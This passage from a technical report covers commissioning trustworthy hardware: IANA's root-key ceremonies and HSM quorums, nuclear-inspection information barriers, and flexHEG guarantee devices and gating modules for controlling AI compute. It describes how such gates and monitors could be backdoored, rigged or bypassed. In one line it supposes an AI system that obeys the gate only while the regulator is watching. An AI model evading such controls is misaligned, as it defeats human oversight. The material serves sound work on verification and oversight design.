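IANA's rules required an HSM certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, but the Luna was a candidate for Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. IANA thought the main thing it would lose was active tamper monitoring, which works even when the HSM is unplugged. When James Mitchell of IANA announced the choice of the Luna on a public mailing list, a subscriber raised the same concern.

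IANA gave two reasons for accepting the loss. Constant monitoring depends on a battery, which can fail. And if intruders reached the HSMs, IANA would respond the same way whichever level the devices had, so it saw no need for extra protection to compensate.

The argument about the battery is sound for a device that spends most of its life in a safe. The argument about the response is weaker, because it assumes that staff notice the break-in and can act in time. A thief who stole a Level 4 device would have to defeat its erasure circuit, while one who stole a Level 3 device might have months to extract the key as IANA moved the world's resolvers to a new key. The Luna's security therefore depends more on the building and the safes.

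IANA changed its rules before it used the new hardware. On 15 March 2024, its cryptographic key manager announced a new edition of IANA's practice statement and updates to four other documents (Foley, 2024).

#### Generating a key before certification

In February 2024, the Luna's certification was still under review. IANA decided to generate and copy the new key anyway, assuming the certificate for the device and its firmware would arrive before the key went into use. It considered the risk low because of the vendor's reputation.

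A manufacturer's reputation is weak evidence about a particular product, as Infineon's predictable RSA keys showed. IANA's schedule was a better safeguard because the new key would not sign anything in the root zone until October 2026, two and a half years after its creation. If the certification had failed in that time, IANA could have discarded the key, as it had discarded KSK-2023. The buyer of a gating device could take the same risk of proceeding before certification only if no AI system depended on the gate yet.

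### The acceptance test

IANA tested the new HSMs on 27 March 2024, a month before it set them up. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* publishes the annotated script of that test and recordings from three cameras. The general rules for such a test are in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which IANA wrote for the Keyper:

1. Staff carry out the test in the key ceremony room, with a ceremony administrator or an internal witness watching.
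2. They check that the tamper-evident bag in which the maker shipped the HSM is intact.
3. They compare the serial numbers of the HSM and the bag with the numbers that the maker sent through a separate channel.
4. When the HSM has passed its tests, they seal it in tamper-evident packaging, write the packaging's serial number in a log and lock the HSM away.
5. At the later ceremony, before anyone sets up the HSM, participants compare its serial number and the bag's with that log.

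The last step addresses the risk that someone could replace an approved HSM with another between the test and the ceremony. The Luna also arrives in secure transport mode, so the recipient can check the firmware and security settings against the strings that Thales emails separately.

The acceptance test needs only four people: a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, a technician and the person who can open the equipment safe. None has to come from outside the organisation, even though this is when staff compare the hardware with the maker's information. An outsider at the later ceremony can see that the bag matches the log, but has to rely on the staff and the recordings for what happened when staff opened the maker's bag.

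Recordings of a commissioning ceremony have to be hard to alter afterwards. A 2014 training script from NSRC, a US organisation that trains network engineers, shows one way to protect them. The participants sign the internal witness's copy of the script. Staff then copy the film for storage on-site and off-site, and the witness makes at least five copies of the script. Each set of records goes into a dated and signed tamper-evident bag. Anyone who wanted to falsify the records would have to change them in both places and replace the bags.

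### Roles and two-person rooms

IANA divides access to the root key so that nobody can reach both the HSM and the credentials that activate it.

| Role | What the person controls | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The script, and a guard key needed for every safe-deposit box | Cannot enter the ceremony room or safe room alone |
| Internal witness | A signed statement that participants followed the procedure | Cannot enter either room alone |
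| Equipment safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | Needs an escort and may not also control the other safe |
| Credentials safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | Needs an escort and may not also control the other safe |
| Crypto officer, seven at each site | The key to one deposit box, which contains credentials for the HSM | Needs the administrator's guard key to open the box |
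| Recovery key share holder, seven in all | Credentials for disaster recovery, stored elsewhere | Can restore a key only with four other holders |
| External witness | A signed statement from outside the organisation | Needs an escort at all times |

The crypto officers and recovery holders come from the internet's technical community and do not work for ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The ceremony room and the safe room, a cage inside it, both require two authorised people while occupied, so one cannot leave the other alone inside.

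Generating a key takes at least nine people: one administrator, two internal witnesses, both safe controllers, three crypto officers and a technician. Setting up the first HSM of a new system takes 20, because all seven crypto officers and all seven recovery holders must attend.

If every lock holds, secretly misusing the key would take at least seven conspirators: the administrator, an internal witness, both safe controllers and three crypto officers. But people can force safes and deposit boxes open, and IANA has procedures for doing so when a lock fails or someone loses a key. The administrator and a few colleagues might then be able to misuse the key without any crypto officers. They would have to damage the locks, break the seals, and hide the damage from the cameras and from the witnesses at the next ceremony.

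### The ceremony of 26 April 2024

The ceremony that introduced the Lunas began at 10 a.m. in Culpeper and was scheduled to run until 4:30 p.m. IANA had spent the previous afternoon on routine signing and replacing two recovery holders, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1*. On the second day, it planned to set up two signing HSMs for Culpeper and two backup HSMs for each of the two sites, then generate the new key, KSK-2024.

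Setting up a Luna creates four kinds of credential, which it stores on small USB tokens:

- **Crypto officer** tokens permit operations with the keys.
- **Security officer** tokens permit changes to the HSM's administration.
- **Audit** tokens give access to its logs.
- **Domain** tokens allow encrypted transfers of keys to a backup HSM.

ICANN planned for all seven of Culpeper's crypto officers and all seven recovery holders to attend in person, because the Luna can split a credential among several groups only when creating it.

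To generate a key under IANA's procedure, participants activate one HSM, which creates the key pair internally. Someone then announces the key's fingerprint, a hash of the public half, to the witnesses. Staff export the public half, back up the private half in encrypted form and restore it onto the other HSM at the site. They seal the equipment and credentials in signed tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

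Announcing the fingerprint lets people check the key years later. A witness who wrote it down in April 2024 could compare it with the key that appeared in the DNS in January 2025 and detect a substitution.

IANA published the key-generation log, the audit log of the computer that operated the HSM, and recordings from three cameras. It also published that computer's operating system and its SHA-256 hash. The operating system is a reproducible build, so outsiders can check it against its source code, but they cannot check the HSM's firmware this way.

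The key then had to reach El Segundo. IANA's couriers for such journeys already hold one of the trusted roles. They should not travel together, each initials every package, and all check the bags on arrival. On 17 July 2024, staff at El Segundo set up two more signing HSMs and brought in the two backup HSMs containing KSK-2024, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54*.

### Switching to the new key

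A resolver without the new key rejects signatures made with it, so its users can no longer look up names. IANA therefore published KSK-2024 in the DNS on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers that update automatically should have begun to trust it on 10 February 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

The switch took place at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. It was the second change of the root key since IANA began signing the root in 2010 (Arends, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, 2026). Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's domain names (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026).

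The faults reported in the first two days of the root zone's key change were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, could no longer look up signed domains, so emails went undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware recognised only the old key. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers both validated the root zone's list of keys, but Google's was still returning a stored copy signed with the old key.

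IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it at a ceremony on 29 April. The next day it intends to introduce six more HSMs and generate the next key, KSK-2027, which will use an elliptic-curve method instead of RSA.

### Quorums and secret sharing

IANA requires three of the seven crypto officers at a site to activate an HSM, and five of the seven recovery holders to restore a key after a disaster. Giving each of seven people one piece of a password would not achieve this, because losing one piece would make the password unusable, and any six of them would have only one piece left to guess.

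In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that avoids both problems. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two do not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of seven people should be able to recover it. A computer chooses two random numbers, say 4 and 5, and uses them to build a formula:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x* + 5*x*², keeping only the remainder after division by 11

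The value at *x* = 0 is the secret. The computer gives the first person *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on, then erases the formula.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Any three people can work out *f*(0). For the first three, the calculation is:

secret = 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 15 − 6 + 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of **7**

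If only the first two people cooperate, they know that the secret is 9 plus the third person's share, again taking the remainder. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they learn nothing about the secret from their two shares. The same reasoning applies to real systems, which use much larger numbers.

The choice of quorum must balance the risk that too many people are dishonest against the risk that too few are available. Suppose each of seven people independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

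| Quorum | Chance that enough people are dishonest to misuse the key | Chance that too few are available to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

IANA uses the lower quorum for signing, which it must do every quarter, and the higher quorum for recovery, which it should rarely need. People's absences are correlated, since one storm or pandemic can keep everyone at home.

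#### How the Luna applies its quorum

The Luna HSM keeps the root key whole inside the device and splits a secret that proves the crypto officers' authority among them. When enough officers present their tokens, the HSM lets them use the key. Shamir's secret sharing can stop two officers from working out the third one's token, but they rely on the HSM's firmware to refuse to sign without all three. A hostile manufacturer could write firmware that ignored the quorum, and the officers would see nothing unusual when they presented their tokens.

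Someone can also make an exact copy of a Luna token after it is created, and IANA uses the tokens without PINs. A person who had three officers' tokens for a few minutes could therefore copy and return them. Protection depends on the sealed bags and deposit boxes showing whether anyone has removed the tokens.

The new HSMs also use identical activation credentials at both sites. ICANN considers this acceptable because each officer's box key still works at only one site. However, copies of the Culpeper tokens would also activate an HSM in El Segundo.

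A quorum offers little protection if there is an easier way to reach the same secret. In the mailing-list discussion *Thales Luna Credentials questions*, a subscriber who had studied IANA's material noticed that staff had set up a new Keyper with three cards already in the facility, when the subscriber had expected them to need five from the recovery holders. This is consistent with IANA's staffing rules, which required three crypto officers but no recovery holders to add an HSM to the existing system. The recovery holders were therefore not the only people who could bring the key into a new device. An outsider could work this out because IANA publishes its records.

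### When ceremonies go wrong

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and IANA held the ceremony on 16 February. The existing signatures covered the root zone until the end of March, so the delay did not affect internet users.

The pandemic caused a bigger problem two months later, because most crypto officers could not travel. IANA held the April ceremony with a small staff, while officers sent in their deposit-box keys and watched remotely. Participants signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so IANA would not need another ceremony that year.

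Both improvisations kept the root zone working but weakened its security somewhat. Officers who post their keys must trust the staff not to open the boxes early, and signatures made nine months ahead must be stored safely until they are due for use. An authoriser that issues licences for an AI system would face the same choice if its key holders could not meet. It would have to let the system stop or keep it running on licences already held in reserve, which a thief could use.

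The administrator decides how to handle an unplanned event after consulting the internal witness, and must record it as an incident. This flexibility is necessary, but a dishonest administrator could stage an equipment fault to justify replacing an HSM or opening a box, and the log would already contain an explanation. For a gating device, the owner and the regulator could agree beforehand which exceptions require stopping the ceremony.

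IANA (2026) reports that the root-key operation passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. That is good evidence that staff consistently follow their controls. The run includes 2020, when something did break, so a clean audit does not mean that everything worked.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A ceremony with nine people and three cameras is practical for a handful of HSMs, but not for thousands of servers. Apple faced this problem of scale with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and described its approach when it announced the system in June 2024.

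At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple checks it again before allowing it into service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys tied to a secret inside the server's security chip. A user's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

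The images made at the factory provide a reference for each individual server, which IANA does not have for its HSMs. Comparing a server with its earlier photographs might reveal an implant added during shipping, even if every serial number matched. Because the final certificate depends on the inspection, users' devices would ignore a server that an employee installed without completing the checks. A regulator could do the same for AI hardware by issuing licences only to gates that had completed commissioning.

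Apple's method gives outsiders less to examine than IANA's. IANA publishes scripts and videos that let them follow the handling of a particular HSM, while Apple's users have to rely on the company and an observer it did not name. Apple also designs the chips, commissions the servers and issues their certificates. Comparing a server with the reference images would not expose a hidden function in the approved design, because the function would be present in both. Ordinary photographs would also not reveal altered circuits inside a chip.

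### What the witnesses cannot see

An external witness at an IANA ceremony can confirm that a sealed bag had the expected number, that three officers presented their tokens and that an HSM displayed a fingerprint. These checks don't show how the chip created the key. If its random number generator had only a few billion possible outputs, like the weakened Intel design, the ceremony would look the same and the fingerprint would still appear random. Whoever had rigged the generator could work out the private key from the public key, without the chip transmitting anything from inside the safe.

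Adding witnesses or Luna HSMs would not solve this problem. The four signing HSMs introduced in 2024 are the same model, and all hold copies of a key that one of them generated. A flaw in that device's generator would therefore affect every copy.

Using HSMs from several makers could reduce dependence on one design. In threshold signing, each device creates and holds only its own share of a key, and a minimum number of devices must cooperate to produce a signature. Under a two-of-three rule, one rigged HSM could not sign alone or reveal enough to reconstruct the key. The devices must create their shares jointly, however, because a single machine that generated the key and then split it would hold the complete key. The operator would also have to buy, test and maintain three products, and would still be exposed if two of them contained chips from the same compromised supplier.

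## Verification when supplier, operator and inspector distrust one another

A maker's signature is of little use to someone who suspects the maker. If two rival states agreed to limit their AI systems, each would distrust any gate the other had designed. A regulator has a milder form of the problem when the company it regulates buys, installs and runs the gate. Since the late 1980s, arms-control researchers have worked on the similar problem of how to measure one country's nuclear warhead with an instrument whose readings another country will also trust.

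### The host's secrets and the inspector's doubts

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could help, because a warhead's gamma rays depend on its materials and their arrangement. But the measurement could also reveal the weapon's design. Researchers therefore proposed the information barrier, a device that processes the measurement internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

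In a weapons inspection, the host country fears that the measuring device will leak the measurement, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the device. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the researcher Alexander Glaser explains that a host who owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the site can produce "a machine that always gives you a green light".

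Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. According to Brotz's paper *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, both mean confirming that the equipment has the functions the two sides agreed on and no others. Ordinary testing can confirm the agreed functions, but ruling out extra ones is much harder, just as it is hard to rule out a hardware Trojan.

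Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both the inspector and the host. The inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, but by then it may contain secret data, so the host will not want to hand it over.

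Some physicists have tried to avoid recording the secret. R&D World, a trade publication, describes a method in which the host first loads the detector with the complement of the reading expected from a real warhead. A genuine warhead cancels this out and leaves only statistical noise. But the host must prepare the complement and take the measurement in private. Marleau, a Sandia researcher, points out that an inspector who has given up so much control will find the result hard to trust.

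### Joint design and random selection

If neither side will accept the other's finished product, they can design the instrument together. In Brotz's scheme, they first agree on a complete list of permitted functions. Engineers then check the circuit diagram against the list, the board layout against the diagram, and the finished board against the layout. Once both sides have approved a version of the firmware, every later copy must match it bit for bit. Approving the first version requires more judgement, and Brotz notes that many of the tools for doing so do not exist yet.

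Custody still matters after the parties have designed the equipment together. Brotz classifies equipment by the last party to have sole control of it. If the host buys an ordinary computer from a shop and keeps it until the inspection, the inspector should treat it as if the host had built it.

Britain and Norway tried out such negotiations in a joint exercise in 2010. According to the UK government (2012), the host supplied and operated the inspection equipment to protect its security, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. An arrangement of this kind could work as follows:

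1. The host delivers a batch of instruments that should all be identical.
2. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead, and both sides seal it.
3. The inspector picks others at random and takes them home to dismantle in private.
4. After the measurement, the host keeps or destroys the instrument that measured the warhead.

The dismantled instruments have never been near a warhead, so the host reveals no secrets by handing them over. The inspector can also examine them using methods that the host knows nothing about. The roles can be reversed, with the inspector supplying the batch and the host dismantling some units to look for hidden transmitters.

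Finding no tampering in the sampled units does not prove that the device in use is untampered, and comparing units with the agreed design would not reveal a flaw in the design itself.

Johnston and Warner (2020), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, warn about procedures that look protective but do little to stop an adversary, and say they often find them in nuclear safeguards. Selecting an instrument at random would become such a procedure if the host then had sole custody of it overnight.

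### An information barrier from the 1980s

To guard against hidden backdoors, Kütt and Glaser built their prototype warhead inspection system around an old, simple computer, an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s, before anyone had specified such a system, so its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat it. The processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs.

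The researchers added two circuit boards of their own design, one to power a standard radiation detector and one to digitise its signals. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the counts with a template, a measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. It calculates a score:

χ² = sum over the 12 groups of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

*M* is the measured count in a group and *T* is the template's count for that group. For example, if the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a group and the new measurement has 10,300, that group adds 300²/10,000 = 9 to the score. The researchers provisionally set the limit for a pass at 100, but in practice the two countries would have to negotiate it.

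In tests of the prototype with small laboratory sources, cobalt-60 stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added stood in for a fake. The scores from 150 measurements of each were clearly separate. At the count rate expected in an inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes. The program occupied about 4,000 bytes, which is short enough for both sides to read in full.

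This is good evidence that a very simple computer can do the job, but the researchers did not test it on a warhead or weapons material, or test whether a skilled opponent could rig it. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could commission a new chip with a hidden function and print an old date on it. Kütt and Glaser propose using X-ray microscopy to compare the chips with the known circuit, or finding a way to confirm their age. The two sides could also choose computers at random from the second-hand market. These measures would not cover the detector or the two modern boards, which would need separate checks.

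An old processor might be fast enough to check an occasional licence for an AI system, but it could not monitor the system's data. Modern network cards for AI servers can carry 100 gigabytes a second, so the Apple's processor, which runs at a million cycles a second, would have to process 100,000 bytes in each cycle. For tasks between these extremes, a gate could use newer, though still old, technology, such as the 130-nanometre technology whose cell libraries are public.

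### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar mutually trusted device for AI chips, called flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read, encrypt and sign the data that passes. The enclosure is a case around both chips that responds to tampering.

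The guarantee processor serves as the information barrier. For instance, it could sign a statement that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model. It could also block work that broke the agreed rules.

#### Supply-chain risk

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second report in the series, says that a state subject to the checks may help design or manufacture the hardware. That state could, for example, steer the enclosure towards a design that a particular laser attack can defeat. According to the report, such weaknesses are very difficult to protect against. The report also says that governments can probably break the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

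Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose open designs as a partial solution. The two sides could adapt an open-source security chip such as OpenTitan, or design a new one together and require a justification for every choice. An engineer who wanted to insert a weakness would then need a convincing innocent reason for it.

Publishing a design does not guarantee that reviewers will reject a weak one. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, was a published US standard, and many people suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened it. Aarne and Petrie expect open review to work better for software and chip logic than for enclosures, because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical barrier is sound.

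Open designs also reveal nothing about what a factory actually makes. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest controls on production:

- Factory machines would make only the approved chip unless an international representative authorised a change.
- Cameras and a resident observer from each major bloc would monitor each site.
- A different organisation from the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to test sites at random.
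- Inspectors would examine about one finished device in every thousand much more closely, and dismantle some of them.
- Customers would receive randomly chosen devices, as in Flashbots' proposal.

The one-in-a-thousand sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered device if an attacker slipped 1,000 into production, but only a 0.1% chance if the attacker needed just one. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require compromising only one device, whereas secretly training a model would require compromising many. The sample is therefore a much better defence against secret training than against theft.

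#### Cost and readiness

*Technical Options* suggests that flexHEG should add no more than 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances. It guesses that 5% might be acceptable if regulations required the device, and 20% if it had high-level support. These are targets, since nobody has built a complete system whose cost could be measured.

In April 2025, the only prototype the report mentioned relied on power measurements. The report estimated that outside researchers could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years.

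The report's target was to have flexHEG ready by 2027, before companies finished a wave of new data centres. It estimated that deployment might take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing servers, and longer if they had to be built into new AI chips. Chips with flexHEG would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Such a version could still be useful to a regulator before it was secure enough for rival states to rely on.

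### When the chip's designer is a suspect

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence that states could use to verify agreements on AI: features inside AI chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The first three depend on hardware. Their main recommendation is to combine several sources, so that a hidden flaw in one chip would not be enough to conceal a violation.

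Much research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest and only the factory might cheat. Baker and colleagues consider cases where the designer may also be working for the other side. Inspectors then have to check the design as well as the chip, and confirm that the security circuit controls the rest of the chip. Otherwise, a designer could include a well-known open-source circuit as a decoy.

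#### Who can sign new firmware

A chip's designer normally keeps the authority to sign its firmware updates. A hostile designer could therefore supply a clean gate, wait until the buyer had commissioned it, and then disable it with a signed update that the chip would accept as genuine.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the parties need a secure way to revoke the designer's key. The parties would also need to ensure that the chip creates its own private keys securely. Revocation limits the damage from a stolen or misused key, but only after somebody notices the problem. Revocation also has to be outside the designer's control.

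*Technical Options* proposes dividing the authority to approve firmware updates in advance. The device keeps a list of authorised signers and installs an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each signer once. A buyer would have to check the list and the value of *k* in the delivered device, because anyone who loaded a false list could approve false firmware.

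If every signer must approve an update, no single party can force one through, but a state that benefits from a flaw can block an urgent repair. Operators could also decline to install an approved update. *Technical Options* proposes addressing this with licences that work only with a minimum firmware version.

The parties also need reference values for firmware measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create these jointly by simulating an approved start-up on hardware that keeps each side's information private, for example through confidential computing. Attacks using memory interposers broke that kind of protection in 2025, so the simulation would have to run in a place where neither side could access the hardware alone.

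#### Scanning many layers at once

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that removing and photographing a chip's layers could be slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100. They suggest that inspectors work in parallel by exposing a different layer in each of many copies of the chip, examining several samples at once, and dividing each layer among many electron beams. Inspectors could also scan only the most important parts.

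Photographing the layers of an H100 to check for tampering could be very expensive. At the speed of Puschner's experiment, photographing 100 layers in about 13 days would take 10,000 microscopes and 100 chips. The real number might be lower because the upper layers have larger features, or higher because the H100's smallest features are finer than those in the experiment. One microscope could photograph each layer of a separate four-square-millimetre security chip in about six days.

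Photographing different layers on different copies of a chip works best if an attacker has altered every copy in the same way. If only one copy is altered, inspectors may photograph an unaltered layer of it and miss the change. To detect tampering with individual chips, they would have to photograph every relevant layer of each chip they sampled.

### Processors from rival makers

Two blocs that cannot agree on a supplier could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through both and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would then achieve nothing unless the other had a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

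The arrangement makes sabotage easier, however. A bloc could program its own processor to disagree on a chosen day and shut down the other side's AI systems. *Technical Options* suggests using three processors and following the majority, but warns that extra processors may still increase the risk of sabotage. The number of rigged processors needed depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Rigged processors needed to allow a forbidden action | Rigged processors needed to block a permitted action |
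|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 1 | 1 |
| Two must both agree | 2 | 1 |
| Two out of three must agree | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |

If *k* of *n* processors must agree, it takes *k* rigged ones to allow a forbidden action and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a permitted one. For a given *n*, raising *k* therefore makes cheating harder but sabotage easier. Two out of three is a reasonable compromise, but a third maker independent of both blocs may be hard to find.

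Some outputs should differ, because each processor in a secure device should generate its own random numbers. The device could combine the two numbers so that the result is unpredictable if either one is. Each processor would first have to commit to its number by publishing a hash of it. Otherwise, one processor could receive the other's number before choosing its own, and so control the result.

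The circuit that compares the two processors' outputs also has to be trustworthy, because an attacker who controls it can ignore both processors. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. A comparison circuit can be very simple, so it may be the best place to use old technology with large, visible transistors.

Even when the processors agree, a rigged one could leak the data they both see, by radio or in the timing of its messages. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra processor to be affordable. They illustrate this with total overhead rising from perhaps 5% to 10%, but these figures are not an estimate for a particular design.

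The blocs could instead build enclosures for each other's AI chips. Each would want to make one that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend the same arrangement for guarantee processors, because a bloc could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing system to restrict its rival's chips.

### The inspector's own hardware

An inspector who distrusts the operator's equipment can bring their own. Baker and colleagues prefer inspection devices separate from the AI chips in some cases, because AI chips have to be fast, whereas an inspection device can sacrifice speed for security. The inspector can buy from a trusted supplier, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers to expose a backdoor that affects only one supplier's device.

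An operator has reason to worry that a network tap able to read its data could be used to steal its AI models, or that a gate supplied by a rival state could be used to shut its systems down. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the operator scan every device, dismantle a random sample and watch the manufacturing. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder for them to send out data or receive a command to fail all at once.

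Another proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers for analysing sensitive data. The inspecting side supplies the computers and guards them against tampering. The operator controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, limits the data that can leave and searches people on their way out. Each side directly protects what it is worried about instead of relying on the other's inspection.

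A regulator has an easier task than a rival state, because it can order a gate from a supplier the company does not control and keep custody until installation. It should still expect that the company might cheat. *Technical Options* gives the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped alter cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. An AI company could likewise make its system obey the gate only while the regulator is watching, so the regulator should run some tests without warning and under normal working conditions.

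### Secrets and new access

A strong objection to mutual inspection is that every check gives somebody more access. Reviewing a chip's design may reveal trade secrets. Dismantling a gate may show an attacker how to defeat it, and a device that inspects AI models is in a good position to copy them.

Petrie and colleagues reply that flexHEG could keep the sensitive data on the device and release only the answer to an agreed question. The principle is sound, but it depends on the same hardware the two sides are trying to verify. Baker and colleagues add an outside limit on how much data a device can send. This would make it hard to steal a large model, but could still let through a 256-bit key, which takes only 32 bytes. So the operator would also need to check what each message contains, and the messages would need a fixed format with little room to hide anything.

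Inspecting a chip's design could expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues respond that companies might gain customers by showing that their chips are secure, and cite reports that thieves have already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips. These thefts are a weak argument for disclosure, because a company whose secrets have reached one rival still has reason to keep them from others. A small, separate guarantee processor is a better solution, because its makers can publish its whole design without revealing how the AI chip works.

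A more serious risk is that a foreign government will withhold licences for political reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a system in which the operator's own state issues the licences from a small number of known chips, and the inspecting state monitors all communication with those chips. The inspecting state would see every licence but could not refuse one. It could report a violation quickly, but would need diplomacy or retaliation to stop the violation.

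## A commissioning procedure for an AI gating device

Suppose a data centre orders 20 modules that can cut the power to an AI cluster with 12 racks of GPUs. Twelve modules will each control one rack, laboratories will dismantle five, and three are spares. Each rack's electricity passes through a switch in its module. The switch stays closed only while the module has power and holds a valid permit. An authoriser sends a new signed permit every few minutes, and each lasts ten minutes. The authoriser can also open the switch at once with a signed stop command. A regulator that does not fully trust the operator appoints an independent tester.

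The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard. It combines checks that hardware buyers already use with tests from industrial safety. The numbers in the third column refer to the five claims: the device is the right unit (1), its parts and firmware are approved (2), it has no hidden circuitry (3), only authorised parties hold its keys (4), and its gate covers every path and fails to the intended state (5).

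| Step | Who performs it | Claims | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the specification before ordering | Regulator and operator | 5 | The supplier cannot meet a requirement |
| 2. Test a module at the factory | Supplier, with the tester watching | 2, 5 | Any required function fails |
| 3. Check seals, serial numbers and transport strings on arrival | Tester, with the operator watching | 1, 2 | Anything does not match |
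| 4. Challenge each module's factory key in an isolated room | Tester | 1 | Wrong key or no valid answer |
| 5. Compare parts and signed firmware measurements with the approved values | Tester | 2 | Any unexplained difference |
| 6. Measure the power use of all 20, then dismantle five chosen at random | Tester and two laboratories | 2, 3 | One module differs from the rest, or a laboratory finds a hidden change |
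| 7. Install 12 modules and bind each to its rack | Operator's technicians, with the tester watching | 1, 5 | A rack runs without its module |
| 8. Load the trigger keys | Key holders and tester | 4 | A fingerprint differs, or a module obeys another key |
| 9. Test the installed gate | Tester, with the operator's engineers | 5 | A stop fails or comes late, or the AI system keeps running another way |
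| 10. Remove test settings and sign the record | Regulator, operator and tester | All | Any step lacks a signed result |

A torn bag disqualifies only the module inside it, which the operator can replace with a spare. But if a dismantled module contains a hardware Trojan, all 20 modules are disqualified, because the foundry probably made their chips together. The key holders wait for the laboratories' results before loading any operational keys, so a module rejected in the first six steps never contains an operational key.

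### Tests from industrial safety

A chemical plant may have a sensor that detects excessive pressure, a small computer that decides whether to act, and a valve that shuts off the supply. Engineers call this a safety instrumented system. The gating module's receiver, processor and power switch correspond to those three parts.

The main standard for such systems in the process industry is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its requirements appear in IEC's *Functional safety* (2016). IEC (2026) still included that edition, with a 2017 amendment, in the set of documents it issued in February. The standard describes a factory acceptance test before delivery, a site acceptance test of the installed system, and periodic proof tests to find faults that develop later.

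Data centre commissioning already follows similar stages. ASHRAE, a professional body for building engineers, describes five levels, from factory tests to a test of all the systems together. FMJ's *Beyond Traditional*, an article for facility managers, adds scripted failures and witnesses from several parties. A gate's site test would fit into the final level. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, advises verifying every design requirement instead of a sample, which here means testing all 12 installed modules.

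IEC 61511 deals mainly with faults and mistakes, and much less with sabotage. It requires the assessment team to include a senior person from outside the project team, but that person may work for the same company. For a gate that restricts the operator, the tester should come from outside the operator's organization.

### Setting the limits before ordering

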